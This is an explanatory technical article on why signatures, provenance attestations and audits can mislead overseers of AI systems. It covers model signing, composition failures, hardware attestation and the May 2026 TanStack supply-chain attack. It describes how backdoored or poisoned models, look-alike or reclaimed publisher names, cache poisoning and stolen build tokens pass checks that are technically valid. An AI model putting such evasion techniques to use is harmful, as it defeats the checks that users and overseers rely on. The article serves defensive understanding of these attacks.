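# When trusted-component signatures mislead oversight of AI systems

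## What signatures, attestations and audits prove

An AI system in use combines a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with other components. These include a chat template (a small program that turns a conversation into input text for the model), ordinary software packages, and tools for searching the web or sending email. The system may also include adapters (small sets of weight changes that give the model a skill or a style) and a monitor that tracks what the model does. Different people make these components, and whoever runs the assembled system may have made none of them.

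An overseer, meaning anyone who has to decide whether such a system may run, wants to know whether the system as a whole is harmless. Nobody can determine that by inspecting billions of weights, so overseers rely on checks of the components: a signature on the model file, a record of how someone built a package, a certificate, an auditor's report. Each check answers a narrow question, so the whole system can be malicious even when every check is correct, because harm can enter at a point that none of them covers.

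### From hash to audit

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest even for a model of several hundred gigabytes. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification for signatures, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same digest. NIST's separate standard on hashing notes that any change to a file will almost certainly change the digest. Comparing digests therefore shows whether two files contain the same bytes, but not where the bytes came from. Someone who can replace a file on a download page can often also replace the digest printed beside it.

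A digital signature links a file to a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and publishes a matching public key. A signing algorithm combines the private key with the file's digest, and anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can then verify the signature. Signing the digest is useful for models because their files are so large. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing framework, hashes the content of a model or dataset and signs only the short digest. Successful verification shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show whether that person examined the file first or had stolen the key.

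The public key is itself only a number, so the verifier also has to know whose it is. A certificate answers that question. It is a statement, signed by a certification authority that both sides trust, which binds a public key to its owner. NIST accordingly separates verification, which is the arithmetic, from validation, which adds assurances such as that the claimed signer really possesses the private key. Sigstore handles the same problem with short-lived keys that it ties to a login identity, plus a public log of signatures, an arrangement that spares developers much of the work of guarding keys, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). (Companies also hold "certificates" of compliance with security standards. Those come out of audits and say nothing about keys.)

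Attestations are signed statements, and two kinds matter for AI systems. A provenance attestation records how a package was built. It lists the build system, the instructions and parameters that system used, and the digests of the other software that went in. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a project that defines such records and grades build systems by level, treats provenance as a record of what happened and leaves whoever installs the package to decide whether that was good enough. A correct record can describe a build that ran code the package's producer never intended. The second kind comes from hardware. A processor with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip, can sign a measurement of the code loaded there to identify what is running.

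*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) lists these dangers of downloading models: an attacker may replace a good model with a malicious one, or the model may have been trained with a vulnerable version of a software framework or on poisoned data. Checking for the genuine publisher's signature exposes the replacement but not the other two problems, because they arise before signing and the publisher signs the model in good faith. The paper therefore also calls for publishers to prove properties of their datasets.

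An audit shows whether a person or firm examined something, within a stated scope and at a stated time, and what they found. Auditors may read code, test a model or interview staff. They can assess behaviour, which signatures do not cover, but their findings depend on judgment, sampling and the chosen scope. The same is true of automated scanners, which use a program in place of the auditor. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is stricter, though *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that every such proof needs strong assumptions.

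Signatures also rely on the assumption that nobody can forge one without the key. That assumption could weaken as new attacks are found, so this account is limited to what was known in December 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, though the work affected no production systems. A later Anthropic result gives quantum computers a new method against ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist them, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. In the first week of December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses behind a warning from the US National Security Agency.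 *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the labs are withholding the methods and will switch their own systems by mid-2027; the labs say there is no immediate threat. In the failures of 2025 and 2026 that matter for overseers of AI, the checks were misleading even though the cryptography was not broken.

### Which properties survive assembly

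Write P(A) for "component A has property P", and A ⊕ B for the composite of A and B. The property P composes if, for every A and B,

P(A) and P(B) together imply P(A ⊕ B).

The answer can depend on what ⊕ stands for. It could mean putting files side by side, feeding one program's output into another, or averaging two sets of weights, and a property may survive one of these operations but not another. Security evaluators have long known a practical version of this problem. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* calls the task of working out a system's security from an analysis of its components "the composition problem".

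If the files in two folders are unchanged, so are the files in the combined folder. Suppose a publisher signs a list of file names, each with its digest, and let P(X) mean that every file in X matches the list. If folder A with the weights and folder B with the template both pass, then P(A ⊕ B) holds, because every file in the combined folder comes from A or B. This argument holds whatever the files do, so it is dependable, but it shows only that the bytes are unchanged.

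Suppose tool A reads the user's private notes into the conversation but cannot send anything out, and tool B posts text from the conversation to a public web page but cannot access the notes. Neither tool can publish the notes on its own, but an agent with both tools can, even though every file still matches the signed list.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest example of this kind of failure. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are harmless capabilities, f is a forbidden one, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. A system can reach the capabilities it starts with, plus any it gains by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions all hold until nothing new appears. A system that starts with only u₁ or only u₂ gains nothing, but one that starts with both reaches f. A diagram in which each arrow starts from a single capability cannot represent this failure unless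 someone adds artificial "both of these" nodes.

Spera presents this as the first formal proof for AI capabilities, but concedes that security researchers have studied attackers who combine permissions for decades. Given a complete list of rules, a program can compute everything a composite can reach, in time roughly proportional to the size of the list. Checking the composite therefore takes little compute once someone has written down that reading notes and posting text together make a leak possible. Getting the list is the hard part, and Spera leaves learning the rules from activity logs as an open problem. In 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained at least one joint condition (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). That figure counts dependencies of any kind, including harmless ones, so it does not measure the rate of harm.

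### Two systems that keep secrets apart and leak together

The tool that touches the secret is obvious in the notes example, but less so in a computer security case from Daryl McCullough's work in the late 1980s on military systems that serve users with different clearances. *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examine what happens to secrecy when secure systems are "hooked up". A later report that McCullough co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), sets out an example in full.

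Users with clearance are called "high" users, and those without it are called "low" users. A system keeps high users' inputs secret, in the sense used here, if nothing a low user observes rules out any possible sequence of those inputs.

System A receives and sends any number of secret messages. At some point it publicly announces "stop", and then whether the number of secret messages before the stop was odd or even. A can also send secret messages of its own at any time. A low user who sees "odd" therefore cannot tell whether a high user's message or one of A's own made the count odd, so every sequence of high inputs remains possible. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of announcing it, and every sequence of high inputs remains possible there too.

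When the two systems are connected, the secret messages each one sends go to the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. If s messages pass between them before the stop, and high users outside send a messages to A and b messages to B, then A announces whether s + a is odd or even, and B does the same for s + b. On its own, each system relied on the unpredictable s to hide the users' messages. But s now appears in both sums and cancels, so the announcements differ exactly when a + b is odd. A low user who sees "odd" from A and "even" from B knows that some high user has been active. The leak is a single bit, but Brackin and colleagues warn that a designer can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

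McCullough's solution was to require each part to have a stronger property, restrictiveness. A restrictive system must respond to a low input in the same way whether or not a high input came just before. System B violates this because a secret message that arrives immediately before "stop" changes what B announces afterwards. Formally, if two internal states differ only in secret information, inputs that look the same to a low user must lead both to states that again differ only in secret information, and any output from one must have a counterpart from the other that looks the same to a low user. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proves that connecting restrictive systems produces another restrictive system. However, the definition covers only systems that accept any input at any moment, and it rejects system B even though B leaks nothing on its own.

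Other researchers restricted how systems may be connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, worked out which secrecy properties survive which kinds of connection. Several survive when one system feeds another one-way, but far fewer survive feedback, where messages travel in both directions, as they do between A and B. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference, the requirement that high inputs leave the low user's view unaffected, composes when there is no feedback. They also gave a method of connecting systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. By 2002, researchers had identified a small collection of properties that survive any connection, and Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, derived many of the known results from a single lemma. However, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional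 Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that the secrecy condition enforced by practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow can fail when two programs that satisfy it run in parallel.

So people can recover composability, at least for secrecy, if they can define the property exactly and prove things about every part. Learned components make both harder. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns machines controlled by learned software, treats getting from evidence about components to a claim about the system as an unsolved scientific problem. The natural tool is assume–guarantee reasoning, in which each part's guarantee holds as long as its neighbours meet stated assumptions. But the theory is still too weak to handle components that are right only with some probability and that developers keep updating.

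### Four ways a true check misleads

A true statement about a component can lead to a false belief about the composite in several ways. Explaining the cases of 2025 and 2026 requires four of them, including failure to compose.

1. Narrow coverage: the check covered too few parts. Publishers often sign the weights or the packaged program and leave templates and metadata out, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that signing the whole release, and verifying all of it at the time of use, would block the attack it studies.

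2. Later change: the part passed, and then someone altered it. The alteration may be routine, as when a user rounds a model's weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, the setting of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

3. Interaction: every part is present, unchanged and correct by its own specification, and the harm arises from the combination, as with the two note-handling tools or McCullough's two systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* makes the point for verified components as well: proof that each one meets its specification does not settle what they do to each other.

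4. Compromised checking: the checker or the signing process was itself in the wrong hands. In an attack of May 2026, malicious code ran inside a legitimate build pipeline and came out with valid attestations. In SLSA's words, "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended."

Some cases fit more than one category. For example, a template added to a release after signing is both a later change and a part the signature never covered. The distinction is still useful because the categories need different remedies. Signing more files doesn't prevent interaction failures, where every byte was already correct, and repeating a check doesn't help when the attacker controls the checker.

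## Signed models and signed model cards

A developer can sign an entire model release at once, and a common format for doing so has existed since 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a signing tool with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer in April 2025. In June, it published the format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Google (2025) described the aim as letting users verify that an application's model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers".

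Most releases also include a model card, in which the developer describes the model's origin, training, test results and limits. The card usually sits in the same folder as the weights, so the signature covers it too. The signature is no reason to believe what the developer wrote in the card, though users can easily take it as one.

### From files to a signed manifest

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. With Sigstore, the process has five steps.

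1. Hash every file. The tool computes a digest of each file in the folder, for example with SHA-256. It can hash very large files in pieces to save time. It skips Git's bookkeeping files by default, and the publisher can exclude others.
2. List the digests. The tool writes each file's path and digest into a manifest.
3. Sign the manifest. The publisher logs in through an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature goes into a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.
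4. Log the signature. The tool enters the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions. The log also supplies a proof that the entry exists, which lets users verify the model long after the certificate has expired.
5. Verify. The user's tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files on disk again and compares the result with the manifest.

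In symbols, let the release contain files f₁, …, fₙ at paths p₁, …, pₙ, and let h be the hash function. The manifest is

m = {(p₁, h(f₁)), …, (pₙ, h(fₙ))}.

Verification succeeds if the signature on m is valid, the signer is the identity the user named, and the files on disk produce the same m.

Signing a list is more practical than signing each file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a proposal from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that separately signed files can get out of sync and that users would have to collect and check many signatures for one model.

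The format accepts several kinds of identity. *Model Transparency*, the documentation for Red Hat's build of the tool, lists Google, GitHub and Microsoft logins for people. Automated systems can sign as, for example, a particular GitHub workflow, a GitLab project or a Google Cloud service account. Publishers may instead use their own keys or company certificates, but the public log records only signatures made through Sigstore.

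Of NVIDIA, IBM, Google and Red Hat, only NVIDIA describes model signing as routine. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's Granite models and labels the feature experimental. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, worked with OpenSSF on a prototype that signs models during upload, which OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for validating signed models on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many servers. Red Hat's build is a technology preview, and PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, dates its version 1.0.1 to 27 April 2026.

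### One release, ten changes

Suppose a company called Larkfield releases a medical chatbot model named Heron. The release folder holds the weights, a configuration file with the number and size of the model's layers, a tokenizer that splits text into the units the model processes, and a model card. Larkfield signs the folder as release@larkfield.example.

| Change | Does verification fail? |
|---|---|
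| An attacker alters a single weight | Yes, the digest no longer matches |
| An attacker swaps two entries in the tokenizer | Yes |
| An editor corrects a spelling mistake in the card | Yes |
| A user renames the configuration file | Yes, the manifest includes paths |
| A user deletes the card | Yes |
| An attacker adds a fifth file | Yes, unless the user has told the tool to ignore unsigned files |
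| An attacker alters a file that Larkfield excluded from signing | No |
| An attacker alters the weights after the check | No, unless the user checks again |
| The chatbot's operator adds a hidden instruction to every conversation | No, the instruction is not in the folder |
| Larkfield itself trains a backdoor into the weights and then signs | No |

The spelling correction fails the check just as the altered weight does. A failed check shows that something changed, but the user still has to find out whether the change was malicious. The same rules would apply to a chat template if Larkfield put one in the folder.

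Two of the exceptions come from options in the tool. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 added the setting that ignores unsigned files. It also began recording in the signature which files the publisher had excluded, and the tool can now skip those files automatically during verification. Both features are convenient, but a user who sees "verification succeeded" needs to know whether either was used.

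The program that checks signatures also has to work. In version 1.0, the command-line tool reported success and returned a success exit code even when verification had failed. An automated pipeline that relied on this exit code would have accepted a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### What Larkfield wrote in the card

Heron's card contains three statements that a hospital might care about: Larkfield trained the model on two million licensed medical articles, it started from an open model called Osprey, and Heron refused 97% of harmful requests in a safety test.

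Suppose all three claims are false. The training data also included 50,000 stolen patient records, the base was a different model whose licence forbids medical use, and the true refusal rate was 71%. Larkfield writes the card, the tool hashes it, and Larkfield signs the manifest. The hospital's check succeeds, as it should, because the card on its disk is the one Larkfield signed. None of the three conditions for verification depends on what the card's text means.

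To check the training data, the hospital would need the dataset and some evidence that Larkfield used only that dataset. Repeating the training would not provide that evidence. Huynh and Hardouin point out in *PoisonGPT* that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, even when the developer has published the whole process.

The claim about Osprey is just as hard to check with digests. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) changes the weights, so the new file's digest looks nothing like the old one. Someone would have to compare the two sets of weights directly. To check the safety score, the hospital would have to rerun the test on the signed weights with the same questions and scoring rules.

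CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Whether it guarantees that users get the model the developers created depends on when the publisher signs. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends signing during training, because model hubs don't indicate whether an upload matches what the developers meant to train. NVIDIA signs just before publishing. An insider who altered a model after training but before signing would get a valid signature on the altered version. CoSAI mentions this danger when it recommends one attestation at the end of training and another at publication.

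### Whose signature it is

An attacker can open a Google account, sign a malicious copy of Heron with it and upload it. The signature is valid, the public log entry is genuine and the files match the manifest. Only the signer's identity is wrong, so the user has to tell the verification tool which identity to expect. Red Hat explains that verification, unlike signing, cannot run on a standard configuration because there are "no sensible defaults".

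IBM's instructions, for example, tell users to expect the address granite.preview@ibm.com and confirmation of it by IBM's own login service. Users need both because an address is only as reliable as the service that checked who was using it. They also need a trustworthy source for the expected address, because an attacker can replace an address on the download page as easily as a digest.

NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with the catalogue page for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, but its instructions tell users to check signatures with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check identifies NVIDIA as the signer but doesn't show that Meta released the same files.

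Many users don't check signatures and instead rely on the publisher's name on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, Unit 42, shows how an attacker can take over that name. Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by its publisher and model name, such as Larkfield/Heron. If Larkfield deletes its account, anyone can register the name Larkfield and upload a different model as Larkfield/Heron. Programs that had been failing because the model was missing then start working again, but they load the attacker's model.

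The takeover is harder to notice if another company buys Larkfield, because users see no interruption at any point. After the sale, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the model's new address. If the new owner then deletes the old Larkfield account and an attacker registers that name, the redirect stops working and the old name leads to the attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI offered some Hugging Face models with a green check mark, which meant Google had verified that the platform could deploy them. Several kept the mark after their publishers deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code for remote access, and gained entry to the isolated environment in which Vertex AI ran it. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and found thousands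 of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without owners and blocking their deployment.

Their main advice is to request one exact version of a model by its commit identifier, a code that Git derives from the content. This works well for users who already know a good version. It doesn't help them decide whether a later version comes from the same publisher, but a signature does. The attacker who took over the name Larkfield on Hugging Face still couldn't sign as release@larkfield.example.

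That protection works only if nobody else can take over the signer's identity. In the Kaggle prototype, that identity is the uploader's Kaggle account. If a site that recycles account names adopted this design, whoever claimed an abandoned name could also sign under it. The site would have to retire old names or tie signatures to something it never reissues. Email addresses have a similar weakness when a company lets its web domain expire.

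Look-alike names are an older trick. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved normally. They uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real publisher, EleutherAI. On ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. A signature would have exposed the copy to anyone who checked that the signer was EleutherAI. But a user who misread the name could have verified a signature from "EleuterAI" without any warning, and an honest model card with the benchmark score would not have alerted them to the edit.

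### What signing is good for

Signing is most useful when someone changes a model on its way from publisher to user. Unit 42 demonstrated this kind of attack in 2026. According to VPN Central's *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Could Let Attackers Hijack Machine Learning Model*, the researchers arranged for a customer's upload to Vertex AI to land in storage they controlled. A program replaced the model about 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Vertex AI read the file about a second later. The customer had uploaded a legitimate model, so inspecting it beforehand could not have revealed anything wrong. If Vertex AI had verified the customer's signature immediately before loading the file, the replacement would have failed the check.

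Users who verify a model's signature against the right identity don't have to trust the network or any company that stores or forwards the model, such as the hub or a mirror site. CoSAI claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering the model, but this holds only for users who verify the signature as close as possible to when they load the model.

Signing also makes a culprit easier to trace. If researchers find a backdoor in a signed copy of Heron, Larkfield can't blame a download site for adding it. Either someone at Larkfield signed the backdoored files, or someone else gained control of Larkfield's signing identity. The public log helps distinguish these cases because it records each use of the identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a safeguard against a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name. The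 log can't prevent such a release, and it exposes one only if the company watches for unexpected entries, as Red Hat advises. If an attacker signs with a throwaway account, the signature can be traced only to that account.

These are strong reasons to sign every model, but signed files can still be malicious. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, recalls the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went undetected for months partly because they carried a valid signature. Pearcy therefore recommends scanning models for malicious code as well as signing them.

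### Making the card's claims checkable

CoSAI proposes turning the card's statements into separate signed claims, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A". An integrity claim gives a model's digest. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score. Companies could then write rules for their software to enforce, such as rejecting any model that lacks a training-data claim from an approved signer.

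CoSAI expects organisations to begin with signatures like Heron's, then link each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and finally add detailed records of training and testing. The tools are still at an early stage. Red Hat's documentation describes storing model-card information in the signed statement as something for "the future".

A signed provenance claim for Heron would name Osprey by its digest, and the hospital could confirm that Osprey's publisher had signed a model with that digest. But the hospital would still have to trust Larkfield's claim that Heron came from Osprey. CoSAI also allows other parties to add claims, so an independent laboratory could run the safety test and sign the result. The hospital would then have to trust the laboratory instead of Larkfield for the safety score.

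The proposal relies on reputation to keep signers honest, because a consumer who discovers a false claim can stop trusting whoever signed it. This gives a large company with many customers a good reason to be careful. It does much less to deter someone with a new identity and no reputation to lose. It also has no effect until somebody discovers the false claim, which might take years if, for example, a training set contains stolen patient records.

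Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, replace part of this trust with hardware. Their system trains or tests a model inside a processor's trusted execution environment. A small program there, the measurer, hashes the inputs, carries out the computation and hashes the output. The processor then signs the result. For training, the signed record contains

h(M), h(A), h(D) and h(T),

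where M is the finished model, A its architecture, D the training data and T the training settings. A user who trusts the hardware and the measurer then knows that this data and these settings produced this model. Larkfield couldn't add the patient records without changing h(D).

The hospital also needs to know what D is, which a digest alone doesn't reveal. A second attestation can state a measurable property of the same dataset, such as the ratio of women to men, without disclosing the data. If no program can compute a property, such as whether the articles were licensed, a trusted organisation has to examine the dataset and sign a certificate for it. Matching digests connect these records, since the certificate covers D and the training record links D to M. Test scores can be linked in the same way.

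The user must still trust the chip maker, whose keys certify the processor, and the organisation that examined the data. Someone also has to confirm that the measurer computes what its name suggests, and in the prototype the list of approved measurers was hard-coded into the verifying program. An attacker who extracts the processor's signing key can forge any record. Duddu and colleagues add that attestation guarantees which computation ran, not that it was correct. If a developer uses a privacy-protecting training method that has a bug, the attestation correctly confirms that the method was used, but the model may still leak data.

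In their experiments, attestation added at most 0.32% to the time training took in protected hardware. However, their largest model had only 14.7 million parameters, and even a modest language model has several hundred times as many. In the thesis *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, Chantasantitam (2026) notes that earlier hardware-based systems worked only on ordinary processors, while developers train large models on graphics processors (GPUs).

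*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models. It combines an Intel processor that protects an entire virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that attests its own configuration. The training data can exceed 800 gigabytes, which is too much for protected memory, so it stays on a disk where the provider could alter it at any time. Training also reads the data in random order. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as training reads it and combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the order. In a simplified version, three records with hashes 3, 5 and 9 would add up to 17 in any order. Real schemes use far larger numbers and are designed so that nobody can feasibly find a different set of records with the same result.

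PAL*M also covers fine-tuning, so it could settle the claim about Osprey. The attestation would link the digests of the starting model, the new data and the finished model, so Larkfield could not substitute a different base. Overhead stayed below 11% for common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a formal verification tool to confirm that their protocol meets its security goals if the Intel and NVIDIA hardware behaves as described. They exclude physical attacks on the machine and leave side channels, which leak information through effects such as timing, to other defences.

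Even a complete chain of this kind depends on the data at its start. If someone had secretly added poisoned articles to the medical collection before the certifier examined it, and the certifier had missed them, each later record would be accurate, but Heron would still have learned from the poisoned articles.

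## Malware with valid provenance: the TanStack attack of May 2026

A compromised build process can also produce accurate records. This happened on 11 May 2026 to TanStack, an open-source project whose JavaScript libraries help developers build web applications. Within six minutes, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The packages carried genuine provenance attestations, and all the information in them was accurate.

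AI systems also depend on packages like these in the software around the model. The malware soon spread to the libraries for calling Mistral AI's models, and the same campaign compromised a Guardrails AI package that checks language models' output. Checking the signature on a model's weights would not have revealed either compromise.

### How outside code reached the release

TanStack keeps its source code on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows. The release workflow tested the code and published new versions after a maintainer merged a change into the main branch. A separate workflow measured how each proposed change would affect package size. Both workflows shared a cache, which stores downloaded software so that later jobs don't have to download it again. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) gives the order of events, with times in UTC.

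1. At about 10:49, an outsider submitted a proposed change. GitHub usually waits for a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's code, but the size workflow used a trigger that bypasses this rule. By 11:11 the proposal contained malicious code, and the workflow ran it.
2. The code planted malicious files in the cache, under the label that the release workflow would later look up. The job saved them at 11:29. Two minutes later the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.
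3. At 19:15 and 19:16, a maintainer merged two unrelated fixes. Each merge started a release run, which loaded the cache and executed the planted files.
4. The malware took a login token from the memory of the machine. GitHub gives a running job such a token so that the job can prove which project and workflow it belongs to, and npm accepts it in place of a password. Over the two runs, the malware uploaded two malicious versions of each package.

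TanStack's tests failed in both runs, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the malware uploaded the packages directly.

The size workflow's author had seen part of the danger and given outside code read-only permissions, but those permissions don't restrict writes to the cache. TanStack concludes that the attack needed all three weaknesses (the unsafe trigger, the shared cache and the exposed token). The security researcher Adnan Khan had already described this kind of cache poisoning in 2024, and the attacker copied the token-stealing script word for word from an attack of March 2025.

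### One attestation, field by field

*TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) reproduces the attestation of one malicious package. Kurmi, who works for the build-monitoring company StepSecurity, attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The attestation's main fields were as follows.

| Field | Value | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | Yes, the malware was running on one |
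| Repository | TanStack/router | Yes |
| Branch | main | Yes, a maintainer had just merged a fix there |
| Workflow | release.yml | Yes, this was TanStack's real release workflow |
| Run | 25691781302, attempt 1 | Yes, and this run ended in failure |

The signature was genuine too. Sigstore issues a signing certificate to a job that presents its GitHub token, and the malware had the real token.

The fields in this record identify only the workflow run. They don't show which step of the run produced the package, or that the run had loaded poisoned files from a cache. A user could easily conclude from the record that TanStack's release workflow had made the package from TanStack's source code. The source code on the main branch stayed clean throughout, so a user who followed the attestation back to the source would have found nothing wrong.

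The package itself was much more suspicious. Kurmi compared a malicious version with a clean predecessor and found 124 files instead of 101, and a download of 905 kilobytes instead of 190. Most of the added size came from a single 2.3-megabyte file where the package's own settings did not allow one.

The malicious version also listed a new dependency, with an address that appeared to lead to TanStack's repository. According to TanStack and Kurmi, the code was in the attacker's own copy of the project. GitHub stores such copies together with the original, so it can serve code from a copy under the original's name. This is a better explanation than the one in SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026), which took the address as a sign that the attacker could write to TanStack's repository.

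Repository names caused a separate problem later in the year. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that npm decided which jobs could publish a package by checking the repository's name instead of its permanent ID. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October. The same weakness let researchers take over abandoned model names on Hugging Face. In the TanStack attack, however, the repository name was correct, and the attacker was inside that repository's workflow.

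### Which of the other packages had provenance

The malware was a worm, meaning it spread by itself. When a developer or an automated job installed an infected package, the worm collected passwords and access keys, looked up which other packages the victim maintained, and published infected versions of those. It also left files that would run it again whenever someone opened the project in the editor VS Code or the AI coding tool Claude Code. SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions across more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI.

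Three of the npm packages were Mistral's. Mistral (2026) traced the compromise to a developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. The infected npm versions didn't work, because the attacker had reused a script written for TanStack that looked for a file under the wrong name.

It is less clear whether later victims' packages had valid provenance. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) reports that the worm creates an attestation for every package it republishes, so that these packages also appear to have valid provenance. According to the security blog Patch Day Alert, it is unsettled whether these attestations would pass verification. Snyk's evidence is that the worm generates a key pair and signs with it, but ordinary Sigstore software does the same each time it signs. The important question is whether Sigstore issued a certificate for that key, and in whose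 name.

Malware inside a GitHub job can get a certificate that names the job's workflow, but malware on a developer's laptop runs outside any such job. Mistral's npm packages therefore probably had either no valid attestation or one that named something other than Mistral's release workflow, unless the attacker used credentials from the laptop to start a GitHub job.

The evidence is clearer for version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package, which stole credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program imported it. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), Mistral's repository contains neither this version nor a release run for it, and the upload bypassed the company's usual publishing process. Therefore, no genuine attestation could have linked this version to a release run.

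Version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI's package, a library that developers install to make their AI applications safer, was compromised in a similar way. Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* reports that an attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start workflows in several of the company's repositories, which exposed the secrets needed to publish on PyPI. The attacker added about 15 lines to one of the library's files. SafeDep found that neither Python package had gone through its project's release workflow.

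A user who required a provenance attestation from the project's release workflow would have rejected both Python packages, though this policy is practical only if the project attests all its normal releases. Under the same policy, the user would have accepted every malicious TanStack package.

Credentials stolen in the attack led to a breach at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the malware ran on its build machines at 19:21, less than two minutes after the first malicious upload. Grafana Labs replaced the stolen credentials but missed one, which an attacker used to copy all the company's repositories. The attacker demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay. The company's investigation found no access to customers' production systems.

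### Level 2 or Level 3

The levels in SLSA's *Build* track grade the process behind a provenance record. There are three above zero.

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

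If an attacker replaces a finished package on a download server, Level 2 provenance exposes the replacement, because the signed record belongs to a different file. If the attacker instead alters the package while the platform is building it, the platform signs a record of the altered package, and that record matches the package users download.

Level 3 is meant to prevent this second kind of attack by isolating builds. SLSA requires a Level 3 platform to make it impossible for a build to plant false entries in another build's cache, influence the environment of a later build, or read the platform's secrets, such as the signing key, but the TanStack attack did all three.

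Kurmi and Snyk both described the malicious packages as carrying valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. If this were right, the attacker would have beaten the highest build level, leaving publishers no stronger one to adopt. SLSA's maintainers reply that the attestations were cryptographically valid but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. They add that a Level 3 platform would have prevented the attack.

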